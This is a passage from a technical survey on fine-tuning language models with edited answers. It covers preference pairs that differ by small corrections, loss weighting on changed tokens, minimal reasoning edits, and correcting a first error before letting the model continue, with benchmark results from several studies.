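The first two rows are for Llama2-7B and the rest are for Llama3-8B. On open-ended prompts, bridging improved only the length-adjusted win rate. The model's AlpacaEval answers were about a quarter shorter, so it did roughly as well with fewer words. That would make sense if the original pairs had partly taught the model to prefer longer answers.

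The question-answering result is the better evidence for small differences because the original winners were the dataset's reference answers, which left GPT-4 less room for improvement than the mixed answers in UltraFeedback did. The full method's adjusted win rate fell from 22.4% to 19.8% when GPT-4 edited the losing answer without the winner as a guide, and to 18.9% when it made the winning answer worse instead. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating realistic mistakes because they are trained to write well.

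Pairs in the middle of the distance range produced better models than the closest pairs. Jiang and colleagues divided the UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance and trained a separate model on each with ordinary DPO. With bridged pairs, the model trained on the closest group (average distance 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1) had an adjusted win rate of 10.8%, compared with 14.3% for a group at 0.61. Without bridging, the best group was also in the middle, at 0.73. The groups contain different prompts, so distance may not be the only cause, but these results don't support making edits as small as possible.

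Liquid AI uses revised answers to train its LFM2 models, which are small enough to run on phones and laptops. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the company samples five answers to each prompt from the model after SFT and adds any answers already in the dataset. A group of language models scores them. The best becomes the preferred answer and the worst becomes the rejected one. For prompts that test instruction following, Liquid AI then revises the preferred answer with CLAIR.

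The original method, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, pairs a draft with its own revision, while Liquid AI revises the best answer and pairs it with a different, worse one. The revision can raise the quality of the target, but the two answers need not be close. The company's loss functions include DPO, APO-zero and combinations of them, all adjusted for length, and according to the report, the APO-style part can help anchor the probabilities. LFM2 therefore shows that revision is practical in commercial training, but it does not test nearly identical pairs.

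### Small differences that matter

The two lines of research are compatible if how similar two answers are is treated separately from how useful the pair is for training. When the answers are similar, their irrelevant features cancel, which isolates the difference the model should learn. But the cancellation also leaves only a weak training signal, and a slight imbalance in the shared text can then lower the preferred answer's probability. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results show both effects. Revisions were the best data when the loss pushed up the preferred answer's probability throughout training, but ordinary DPO gained almost nothing from them on the first version of the benchmark.

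*DCRM* (2025) rates a pair highly when a reward model gives the two answers very different quality scores but they are close in both wording and log-probability under the reference model. The Moon correction should score high, since a few changed words turn a false explanation into a true one. Two equally good refusals should score low however similar they are. So should many of the stepwise rewrites on which DPO sometimes failed completely, because some steps may not have been improvements.

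The measure does not predict which answers will gain the lost probability. If the corrected Moon answer becomes 55 times less likely, the model may harmlessly explain the phases correctly in other words, but after the same drop in a refusal's probability, it may comply. Developers can't distinguish these cases by a falling loss, so they have to track the preferred answers' log-probabilities during training and, if those fall, read what the model now writes instead.

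## Training only on the changed words

When a draft and its correction share most of their words, ordinary SFT gives each unchanged word the same weight as a corrected one, and DPO can unintentionally change the probabilities of the shared words. Several groups therefore compare the two versions word by word and train differently on the words that changed.

### Finding the changed words

Software can find the changes by looking for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between. Let $a_i$ be the draft's words, $b_j$ the edited answer's words, and $L(i,j)$ the length of that list for the first $i$ words of one and the first $j$ of the other. Then

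$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if } a_i=b_j\\ \max\big(L(i-1,j),\,L(i,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $L=0$ when either text is empty. The software fills in a table of these values and traces a path back from the last cell to recover the list. Words on the list count as kept, the draft's other words as removed, and the edited answer's other words as added.

| Group | Words in the Moon example |
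|---|---|
| Kept (25) | The first and last sentences, "It shows phases because", and "of" |
| Removed (6) | the, Earth's, shadow, covers, part, it |
| Added (8) | we, see, a, changing, share, its, sunlit, half |

The word "of" counts as kept only because it appears in both "part of it" and "share of its". The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare proteins, works similarly but also scores mismatches and gaps, so it can pair a removed word with its replacement.

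### Masking, weighting and reversing the loss

Once each word has a label, a developer can give each group its own weight. With $y$ for the edited answer and $d$ for the draft, the loss is

$$-\,w_k\sum_{\text{kept}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;-\;w_a\sum_{\text{added}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;-\;w_r\sum_{\text{removed}}\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(d_t\mid x,d_{<t})\big)$$

Ordinary SFT sets $w_k=w_a=1$ and $w_r=0$. Setting $w_k$ to 0 masks the kept words, so the Moon correction trains the model on eight words instead of 33. The kept words remain in the model's context.

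*HyperEdit* (2025), a method for models that edit text on instruction, adds the average loss over the changed tokens to the ordinary loss, giving the two equal weight. If the ordinary loss is also an average, each added word in the Moon answer counts about five times as much as a kept one. This should discourage the copying that Wang and colleagues saw when they trained a model to edit drafts.

The last sum, called an unlikelihood loss, trains the model not to produce the removed words. It pushes a removed token's logit down with strength equal to the token's probability, so it acts most on words the model was confident about, which aren't always where the mistake began. For example, after "It shows phases because the Earth's", the model is almost certain to write "shadow", so "shadow" gets one of the strongest pushes even though the model went wrong two words earlier.

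Deletions cause another problem. If the editor only removes the middle sentence of the Moon answer, the edited answer has no added words for a masked loss to train on. The model should have continued with "At full Moon" instead of starting another sentence about phases. "At" is therefore the word it needs to learn at that point, but the alignment labels "At" as kept, so the loss skips it.

### Learning from doctors' edits

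Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained on all three groups of words. Their method, SALT (Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training), raises the likelihood of words that editors kept or added and lowers that of words they removed. (The printed formula penalises the added words too, which contradicts the paper's description and is probably a misprint.)

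T5-small, a small language model, drafted clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and scribes then corrected the notes as part of their normal work, changing about 6% of the tokens on average. The researchers trained the model on 70 notes from seven physicians, divided into 1,279 short summaries. The table compares SALT with SFT on the edited summaries, with and without some of the model's older training data mixed in. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, and the other score measures how many medical terms they share.

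| Training | Edited notes, ROUGE-1 | Edited notes, medical terms | Older notes, ROUGE-1 | Older notes, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.07 | 48.97 |
| SFT | 57.77 | 61.02 | 34.27 | 46.45 |
| SALT | 58.39 | 62.13 | 34.79 | 47.06 |
| SFT with older data | 59.57 | 62.52 | 35.55 | 48.25 |
| SALT with older data | 60.43 | 63.44 | 36.26 | 48.69 |

SALT beat SFT in every column, but by at most about a point, with overlapping confidence intervals. Adding older data helped more. In the last row, the researchers also applied SALT to that older data by treating its human-written summaries as if they were edits of the model's drafts. Because these "imitation edits" changed 46% of the tokens, the researchers discarded the most heavily changed examples and stopped penalising isolated mismatches, which were often just punctuation or plurals.

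Word counts give clearer evidence that SALT taught the model to avoid its old mistakes than that it taught the model the editors' wording. Compared with summaries from the SFT model, summaries from the SALT model contained 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed and 3% more of the words they had kept. They contained 7% fewer of the words that editors had added, but 7% more of the added medical concepts.

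T5-large scored slightly lower on ROUGE-1 with SALT (63.47) than with SFT (64.28) when the researchers did not mix in older data. The doctors had corrected T5-small's drafts, so T5-large would not necessarily have written the words they removed. Penalising those words could teach it little about its own errors.

Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO, using GPT-2 (117 million parameters). SALT reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.394, SFT 0.381, and DPO 0.379 or 0.372 depending on $\beta$. They attribute DPO's lower scores to the way it penalises the whole draft, even when most of the words are fine. That fits what other researchers found about nearly identical pairs, but the model was small and they tried only two values of $\beta$.

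### Heavier weights inside a preference pair

DPO can also give more weight to the changed words. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators correct false segments in about 1,400 answers by Muffin, a vision-language model. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. In the DPO loss, they replaced each answer's log-probability with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{\text{corrected}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

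where $\gamma$ is 5 and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. Counting words as tokens, the eight added words in the Moon answer would carry 62% of its weight instead of 24%.

The shared opening cancels in ordinary DPO, but dividing by $N$ prevents it from cancelling completely. $N$ is 65 for the corrected Moon answer and 55 for the draft, so each opening word counts slightly more in the rejected answer than in the preferred one. The difference is only about 4% of the weight on an added word, so training makes the opening only a little less likely.

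The weighting contributed less than the corrections. Human raters found hallucinations in 74.7% of Muffin's answers to 146 prompts. Fine-tuning on a standard set of questions about images lowered this to 65.1%, adding the corrections with ordinary DPO lowered it to 57.5%, and weighting the corrected segments lowered it to 55.5%, a further drop of three answers. With weighting, position errors fell from 11.6% to 7.5%, but errors in numbers rose from 11.6% to 14.4%.

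Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) report a clearer benefit in *TD-DPO*. They trained models to act as therapists for autistic children, a role in which a model should not praise a wrong answer just to be agreeable. GPT-4.1 minimally rewrote short replies to make 912 training pairs, each with an agreeable reply and a suitable one. Software aligns the two replies by finding the longest unbroken run of text they share, then repeating the search on either side of it. In the rejected reply, training gives extra weight to the removed words and less weight to the shared words. The preferred reply keeps its normal weights.

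The table shows how often an expert judged that a model's reply avoided this fault on 182 test prompts.

| Model | SFT (%) | Then DPO (%) | Then TD-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 60.4 | 79.7 | 89.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 64.8 | 81.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 87.9 | 92.9 |

Part of this gain may have little to do with identifying the right words to train on. The method reduces the weight on shared words only in the rejected reply, so the upward push on them in the preferred reply is stronger than the downward push in the rejected one. It therefore works somewhat like DPO with an SFT term added. Lai and colleagues did find that ordinary DPO shifted the probabilities of shared tokens more, and that this went along with repetitive output.

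Labelling whole sentences avoids having to align words. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a fact-checking model to label each sentence in pairs of Llama-3.1-8B's own answers. A mask then made DPO ignore false sentences in the preferred answer and true ones in the rejected answer. With the Moon pair, this method would penalise only the draft's middle sentence. The share of sentences without errors rose from 49.2% before training to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and 77.5% with the mask. However, the fact-checker that produced these scores had also labelled the training data, and on a separate measure the mask raised the score only from 23.4% to 25.6%. The mask would probably matter less for corrected drafts, since a good correction leaves no false sentences in the preferred answer.

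### Preferences by segment

Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HiPO*, divide each answer into a restatement of the question, the reasoning and the final answer. They calculate a separate DPO loss for each segment and one for the whole text, then add them up with chosen weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{L}_k$$

A developer can thus train mainly on the reasoning if that is where a model is weak. The researchers trained two models on answers from a mathematics forum, changing the weights on the parts of each answer over three stages. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.5% before training to 53.7% after the last stage, compared with 49.2% after ordinary DPO. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 45.0% to 43.7%, compared with 43.9% after ordinary DPO. Its average was higher, at 46.8%, after the first stage, which emphasised the restatement.

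The comparison with DPO is flawed because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the forum answers into the three segments for HiPO, while the DPO models trained on the unsegmented answers. The rewriting may explain some of Qwen's improvement.

Training on the final-answer segment alone made both models worse, lowering average accuracy by 6.3 points for Qwen and about 2.1 for Llama. *From Utterance to Vividity* (2026), which describes a subtitle translation model, offers a likely reason. Comparing two segments is unfair when different text comes before them. A wrong answer may follow logically from the wrong reasoning before it. If training lowers only the answer's probability, the model may learn to write conclusions that don't follow from its reasoning, as in the airport example.

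A developer can avoid this comparison by checking each segment separately. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Saying Less*, using reinforcement learning on image descriptions. Each segment, which is part of a sentence, earns a reward for naming objects in the picture and a penalty for naming one that isn't there. Their score combines accuracy with the share of the picture's objects that a description covers. On the AMBER benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76.5 before training, 69.9 after training with one reward for the whole description, and 82.8 after training with a separate reward for each segment.

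The model trained on whole-description rewards had learned to avoid errors by mentioning less. With separate rewards, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the rate of invented objects hardly changed (4.9% and 4.8%). The method also penalises passages that mention no objects, which may explain part of the difference. OPA-DPO, whose edited answers seemed to make an earlier model say less, scored 67.8 in the same comparison.

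### Edits of one or two tokens

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, go furthest in narrowing the target. They wanted models to follow instructions about their reasoning traces, such as to reason in Chinese, use only capital letters or stay within a word limit. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Qwen3-32B, the model in training, writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
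2. An editor finds the first violation and proposes a minimal replacement. Scripts handle simple rules such as avoiding commas, and GPT-5 handles the rest.
3. Software keeps the first replacement token that differs from the trace. If the model would then return to its old text, the software adds the next replacement token, and so on until the model takes a different path.
4. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor checks again. The researchers discard traces that still break the rule after ten rounds.

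The kept replacements average fewer than two tokens. The edit loss is the ordinary SFT loss averaged over only these tokens. A second term of equal weight limits the KL divergence from the original model on the text the model wrote after each correction.

In the Moon draft, an editor might replace "the" with "we" after "It shows phases because". The model could then continue correctly, or continue with "see the Earth's shadow on it" and need another edit. Either way, the model writes all the later text to follow the corrected words.

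The researchers compared six systems, including offline and online versions of their method. The offline version uses a fixed set of edits to the original model's traces, while the online version keeps making new edits to the current model's traces, much as DAgger does. SFT imitates the complete edited traces from the offline version, and SFT-GPT imitates complete GPT-5 responses to the same tasks. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each whole attempt relative to others at the same prompt.

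The middle columns show how often the reasoning complied with the instruction. The last column shows accuracy without any reasoning instruction on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Scores for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| System | Trained instructions (%) | Same instructions, new kind of prompt (%) | Unseen instructions (%) | IMO-AnswerBench (%) |
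|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT-GPT | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Online edits | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

Training Qwen to imitate GPT-5 taught it the instructions well but lowered its score on olympiad problems by 18 points. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between GPT-5's reasoning and Qwen's own, which fits the evidence that unlikely targets cause forgetting. The drop would have been easy to miss, because accuracy on the kinds of problems used in training fell only from 96% to 94%.

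The model trained with GRPO never learned to write its reasoning in JSON format. It scored 0% on that instruction, as did the original model. GRPO compares the attempts in a group, so it gets no training signal if they all fail. An editor can still provide a correction in that case.

### Where the loss falls

The most informative comparison is between SFT and offline edits, because both use the same edited traces. SFT trains on the model's own continuations as well as the corrections, and it reached 40% compliance, compared with 87% for offline edits.

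The extra KL term explains little of this gap, since offline edits without it still reached 85% on the trained instructions and 94% on the new kind of prompt. The term mattered much more for unseen instructions, where compliance fell from 68% to 30% without it. The choice of tokens therefore accounts for about 25 points of the 63-point lead over SFT there, and the KL term for 38.

A simple calculation suggests why the continuations are such poor training material. If a model samples text from its own probabilities, the average gradient of that text's log-probability is zero:

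$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

At the start of training, imitating the model's own continuations pushes it in no particular direction. Later, imitating them pulls the model back towards its starting point. This is only approximately true because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. If a 2,000-token trace contains ten corrected tokens, the corrections make up 0.5% of the SFT targets and all of the edit-loss targets.

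The results for individual instructions partly support this explanation. With SFT, Qwen obeyed the word limit 7% of the time and added a required disclaimer 9% of the time, compared with 99.9% and 79% for offline edits. Obeying either instruction depends on what the model does at one or two points in a long trace. For JSON, where the formatting runs through the whole trace, the results were closer, at 66% for SFT and 75% for offline edits. With a second model, Nemotron, SFT reached 45% on disclaimers but only 16% on the word limit.

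This experiment shows that SFT gave the corrections too little weight, but it doesn't establish that imitating the rest of the answer did harm. SFT kept the original model's score on olympiad problems, while offline edits lowered it by four points. Weighting the corrected tokens more heavily in SFT might close much of the compliance gap. The researchers also describe a DPO version that would make the replaced token less likely, but did not test it.

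### Fixed edits and fresh ones

Online edits did better than offline edits on the trained instructions (97% against 87%) but much worse on unseen ones (34% against 68%). The unseen instructions required new structures, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one.

The researchers suggest that fresh edits concentrate on the mistakes the model still makes. Once the model usually obeys the six trained rules, the remaining mistakes are unusual violations, and training on them makes the model more specialised. Fixed edits still cover the full range of the original model's failures, which may teach a more general habit of following instructions.

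That is plausible, but the learning rate also differed between the two versions, falling steadily during offline training and staying constant during online training. Offline edits without the KL term did about as badly on unseen instructions as online edits, and both results varied widely between runs. The online model may therefore have drifted too far from the original in a way the mathematics test did not detect. Running the online version with a falling learning rate or a stronger KL term would help separate these explanations.

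In a further experiment, the researchers used online edits to teach Qwen to draft an answer, review it against the prompt's requirements and revise it if necessary. The editor also corrected mistaken reviews. When the prompt asked for this procedure, the share of answers that met a single requirement rose from 85% to 96% for types of requirement that appeared in training, but fell from 93% to 91% for other types. The model flagged and revised only 18% of its 631 faulty first drafts, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired about one in nine.

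### When the changed word is not the mistake

All of these methods assume that the changed words are the ones worth learning from. But an editor may fix only the consequence of an error, such as the total of a calculation whose third line is wrong. The alignment then labels the third line as kept, and SALT makes that wrong line more likely. Yao and colleagues warn that complicated edits can be misaligned, and that the alignment can't distinguish error corrections from changes made for taste. Jeong and colleagues, who found many unsupported additions in clinical notes, criticise SALT for treating every edit as valid.

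They divide edits by purpose instead of by word. Their "atomic edit" is the smallest change with a single reason behind it. The whole replacement after "because" in the Moon answer would be one atomic edit, including the "of" that word alignment marks as kept. A developer can then accept or reject the whole correction, but another model has to guess the editor's reason.

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives a rejected token less weight if penalising it would also make good text less likely. It compares the token's gradient with the preferred answer's gradient and with the average gradient of all preferred answers, and lowers the weight if the token's gradient points in a similar direction to either. Just matching words between the two answers can miss errors. In the paper's example, a wrong number in the rejected calculation also appears in the correct one, in a different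 role, so word matching would treat it as shared.

With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, this method beat ordinary DPO by an average of 0.97 points on 11 benchmarks. It also kept improving at low values of $\beta$ where DPO deteriorated sharply, which could help a model learn unlikely corrections. However, the formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so it roughly halves the total penalty on the rejected answer. DPO-Shift weakens it in much the same way without examining individual tokens, so some of the benefit may come from the weaker penalty.

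Some faults belong to the whole answer rather than to particular words. An answer can be condescending, badly organised or too technical for the person who asked, even if each sentence would be fine elsewhere. If an editor fixes the organisation by moving a paragraph, the alignment records a deletion and an insertion, and SALT penalises good sentences in their old position. A few such faults do result from a single decision. Yakovleva and colleagues, for example, taught a model to respect a word limit by correcting the point where it should have stopped. A condescending tone has no such point, so a preference between two whole answers is probably the better training signal.

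## Correcting the first error and letting the model continue

If an editor corrects only the wrong step in a calculation, the rest of the answer still follows from the mistake. If the editor also rewrites the rest, the model has to learn from a long passage it might never have written. Several groups avoid both problems by correcting a single step and having a model rewrite the rest.

### Cut, correct, continue

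Suppose a train covers 150 km in two hours and then 90 km in one hour, and someone asks a model for its average speed. The model writes:

> The train travels at 75 km/h for two hours. It then travels at 90 km/h for one hour. The average speed is the average of 75 and 90. So the answer is 82.5 km/h.

The third sentence is the first error. The fourth is wrong only because it follows from the third. The repair works as follows:

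1. A checker, which can be the model itself, finds the first error.
2. Software deletes that step and everything after it.
3. The checker writes a correction or a hint, such as "The average speed is the total distance divided by the total time", and the software adds it to the steps that remain.
4. The model continues from there: "The train covers 240 km in three hours, so the answer is 80 km/h."
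5. The developer keeps the result if the final answer is right.

If the attempt has steps $s_1,\dots,s_K$, the first error is $s_k$ and the correction is $c$, the repaired attempt is

$$s_1,\dots,s_{k-1},\;c,\;s' \qquad\text{with}\qquad s'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{k-1},c)$$

The model samples the continuation $s'$ conditioned on the corrected text, so the two normally fit together, unlike segments taken from different answers. The continuation can still be wrong, because the model may make a new mistake or ignore the correction.

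Yakovleva and colleagues used the same procedure with corrections of one or two tokens. The corrections in this section are whole steps or paragraphs, and they usually contain an idea the model had missed. Developers can also cut and resample without training. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) does this while a model is answering a question.

### Finding the first error

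A reasoning model often corrects a slip a few lines later, so the first false statement isn't always the right place to cut. The InT prompt from Yang and colleagues therefore counts a mistake only if it breaks the line of reasoning and the attempt never recovers. *Distill Until Divergence* (2026), which trains agents that act over many turns, uses much the same definition. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) is stricter about which steps it keeps. Its evaluator compares each step of a diagnosis or legal judgment with written rules and marks it as verified, violated or unresolved. It uses an attempt only if every step before the first violation is verified.

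Keeping the early steps is worthwhile because errors often come late. In InT's failed attempts, more than 60% of the first errors came after the fiftieth step. But a checker can't always find the first error. An analysis in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) started with 88 failed solutions to competition problems and kept the 58 that had a reliably identified first error and a local repair. In nine of those, the error came at the start, so there were no earlier steps to keep.

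*MedEvo* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6-sol to find errors in a smaller model's answers to medical questions with images. Software first flagged steps for GPT-5.6-sol where the smaller model was unusually uncertain, as measured by entropy. Two reviewers agreed with 84.5% of the places GPT-5.6-sol chose to cut. In the other cases, a wrong step may have stayed in the text, and SFT on the whole answer would then teach the model that step.

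### A correction from the model itself

InT doesn't need a stronger model, because a model can often compare its attempt with a reference solution even when it can't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 334 olympiad-level problems that it had failed 128 times each. The model found its first error and wrote one step to replace it. The table shows the results when it continued from different texts.

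| Text before the continuation | Problems solved at least once | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.10 |
| Steps before the error | 31 | 0.07 |
| Steps before the error, then the error | 29 | 0.07 |
| Steps before the error, then a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17 |
| Steps before the error, then the model's correction | 80 | 1.56 |
| Steps before the error, then a 30-billion-parameter model's correction | 101 | 2.87 |

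The correction raised the success rate about 22-fold compared with continuing from the error, though more than 98% of the corrected attempts still failed. The baseline rates look inconsistent with the stated 32 attempts per problem, because solving 29 of 334 problems in 32 attempts each would require a success rate of at least 0.27%. The published rates would fit 128 attempts per problem. The discrepancy doesn't change the main result, because extra attempts could only have helped the baselines solve more problems.

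Removing the error did not help by itself. The model did slightly worse when it resumed from its own correct steps than when it started again, perhaps because those steps had already committed it to a poor approach. An earlier version of the method, described in *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training*, took its corrections from a stronger "oracle" model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the oracle, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 98 of 235 problems from scratch, 120 when it resumed from the steps before the error, and 145 with Gemini's correction. Removing the error did help in this case, possibly because Gemini located the errors more accurately or because the problems were easier.

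Much of InT's benefit comes from the reference solution, since corrections written without it led to only 47 solved problems. The prompt forbids giving away the final answer, but a correction can come close. In one published example, the problem is about blocks of length 2025 and the answer is 2026. The correction mentions a sequence with "exactly $k+1$ distinct blocks of length $k$", which equals 2026 when $k = 2025$. The model's self-check passed this correction because the number 2026 did not appear in it.

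A mathematical idea from someone else is still safer for a model to imitate than a laboratory result that a doctor adds to a clinical note, because the model could in principle work out the idea from the problem.

### Which part of the repaired attempt to imitate

A repaired attempt has three parts: the steps before the error, the correction and the continuation. Yang and colleagues tested which parts to include in SFT, using 235 problems from another collection. They measured the results before any reinforcement learning.

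| Text the model imitated | Problems solved | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the error and the correction | 202 | 7.71 |
| The same, without checking that the corrections can lead to a right answer | 196 | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 162 | 2.87 |
| Steps before the error, the correction and the continuation | 111 | 2.31 |

Training on the early steps can help even though the model wrote them itself. A correction is useful only after the reasoning it was written for, and if SFT changes how the model begins its solutions, the model may never reach the point where the correction applies. Training on the early steps makes the model more likely to begin the same way. Yakovleva and colleagues left these steps out of the loss and still got good results, probably because a rule such as a word limit applies whatever the model has written before.

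The harm from the continuation is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues suggest that imitating one successful continuation narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which would leave later reinforcement learning with less to explore. This could explain why the model solved fewer problems, but not why the share of successful attempts also fell by more than two thirds, since a model that tries fewer approaches can still succeed often with the ones it knows.

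Luck may have played a part, because when very few continuations succeed, a larger share of the successes may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning. If 1.5% of continuations are sound and another 0.5% reach the right number by accident, training on a quarter of the kept continuations means training the model on bad mathematics. Including the continuation also shifts the focus of training away from the correction, since corrections are usually under 200 tokens and complete attempts average nearly 7,000.

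### Likelihood and later reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues also compared InT's targets with other corrections and solutions, ranking them by average NLL under the original model. From most to least likely, the order was:

1. InT's partial solutions
2. complete rewrites that the model wrote with the reference solution in view
3. solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model
4. reference solutions written by people or Gemini

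The models' results after SFT followed nearly the same order. SFT on the unlikely targets also raised the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, while InT left it close to the original. Yang and colleagues describe the link between likelihood and performance as a correlation, and the targets also differ in other ways, such as completeness and length. InT's low average is weak evidence about the correction itself, because most of the target is text the model had already written.

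The full InT recipe first trains on 1,076 hard problems, keeping only corrections from which at least one of 32 continuations succeeded. It then uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to complete solutions by itself. The table compares this recipe with other ways to use the same kind of problems. The first two columns give the share of correct attempts, and the next two give the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

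| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| RL only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| RL with hints in the prompts | 16.9 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 29.9 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| SFT on complete rewrites, then RL | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
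| InT, then RL | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

InT scored highest on three of the four tests and nearly highest on the fourth. On average, it beat RL alone by about 3 points. The paper's averages, 33.7 and 28.3, show a larger lead because they include scores on the training problems. The headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench is also relative to the untrained model, and RL alone gained almost 12 points. That test used only 40 selected problems.

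The clearest result is that imitating the reference solutions directly left the model worse after RL than it had been before any training, even though the solutions were correct and InT's corrections depended on them.

### Hints in a larger model's reasoning

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, applied the same procedure to a larger model's attempts and trained a smaller model on the results. In their method, SPLICE, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking writes the reasoning traces, and Gemini 2.5 models act as a tutor with access to a reference solution. The student is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same model trained with InT.

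SPLICE works as follows:

1. The tutor divides the reference solution into small steps.
2. The larger model reasons about the problem and writes a solution.
3. The tutor judges the solution five times. If it approves every time, the trace joins the training set.
4. If not, the tutor finds the last paragraph of reasoning that made useful progress, and software deletes everything after it.
5. The tutor writes a hint towards the next missing step and rephrases it in the larger model's style.
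6. The larger model continues after the hint, and the process repeats from step 3, within a budget of 15 rounds of writing.

The hints have five levels. The lowest level only names the next goal, and the highest carries out the step where the model is stuck. The level goes up when an attempt fails to make progress and down when an attempt makes progress. In the train example, a low-level hint might be "I still need the average over the whole journey", while the highest-level hint would divide 240 by 3.

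The researchers ran SPLICE on 2,500 competition problems and got 2,130 accepted traces. Of these, 768 needed no hint. The median negative log-likelihood per token, under the base version of the larger model, was 0.25 nats for ordinary traces, 0.29 for SPLICE traces without hints and 0.38 for those with hints.

The hints may account for most of the last increase. They make up about 4% of the training tokens, and the untrained student assigned them about a sixth of the probability per token that it assigned to the larger model's own text. That is a difference of 1.8 nats per token, which would add about 0.07 nats to the average. The estimate is rough because it combines measurements from two models. The hints are also another case in which a few unlikely tokens provide much of the training signal, since they produced a fifth to a quarter of the student's initial SFT loss.

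### Why models ignore inserted text

An inserted hint is useful only if the model builds on it. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) tested four models by inserting the complete correct solution at various points in their reasoning. The models often doubted or discarded the solution, and on one hard problem none of them confidently reached the right answer even with the solution provided.

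Mahdavi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in early trials. After a hint, the larger model either ended its reasoning at once or began the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" and went back to its old approach. This makes sense if we view the model as a text predictor. The hint is short, while thousands of earlier tokens favour the old approach, and a reasoning model has learned that doubt often follows a claim.

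They took three measures against this:

- **Style:** The tutor rewrites the hint so that it reads like the model's own thought.
- **Open questions:** The hint says that the reasoning is unfinished, names something to verify and asks specific questions about the next step. At the highest level, it asks the model to check and use the supplied step instead.
- **Blocked words:** For the next 200 tokens, software prevents the model from ending its reasoning or writing words such as "wait" and "but".

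Restyling probably works better at making a hint look natural than at making the model agree with it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' answers to preference questions. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model recognised the text as foreign, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. A model committed to a wrong approach may therefore resist even a well-disguised hint, which would explain why SPLICE needed the other two measures. Mahdavi and colleagues say the measures made the model follow hints more often, but don't report the effect of each one. On the 370 problems without an accepted trace, the model ignored or contradicted every hint.

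Another option is to train the model to continue from inserted text. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), software deletes a failed line of reasoning and inserts a short summary of what went wrong. Learning when to backtrack did not teach the model to continue after such a summary, so the training data also included artificial summaries followed by correct continuations.

### What the smaller model learned

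Mahdavi and colleagues trained the student with SFT on five sets of traces. They tested it on 90 problems from AIME, a competition with numerical answers, and on 45 proof problems, with 32 attempts at each proof. Three language models graded the proofs from 0 to 7, and their combined grades correlated well with human grades ($r=0.80$).

| Training traces | Number of traces | AIME accuracy (%) | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more | Proof attempts that ended normally |
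|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 | 1,268 |
| Unaided successes only | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 | 827 |
| All SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5 | 1.21 | 25 | 843 |
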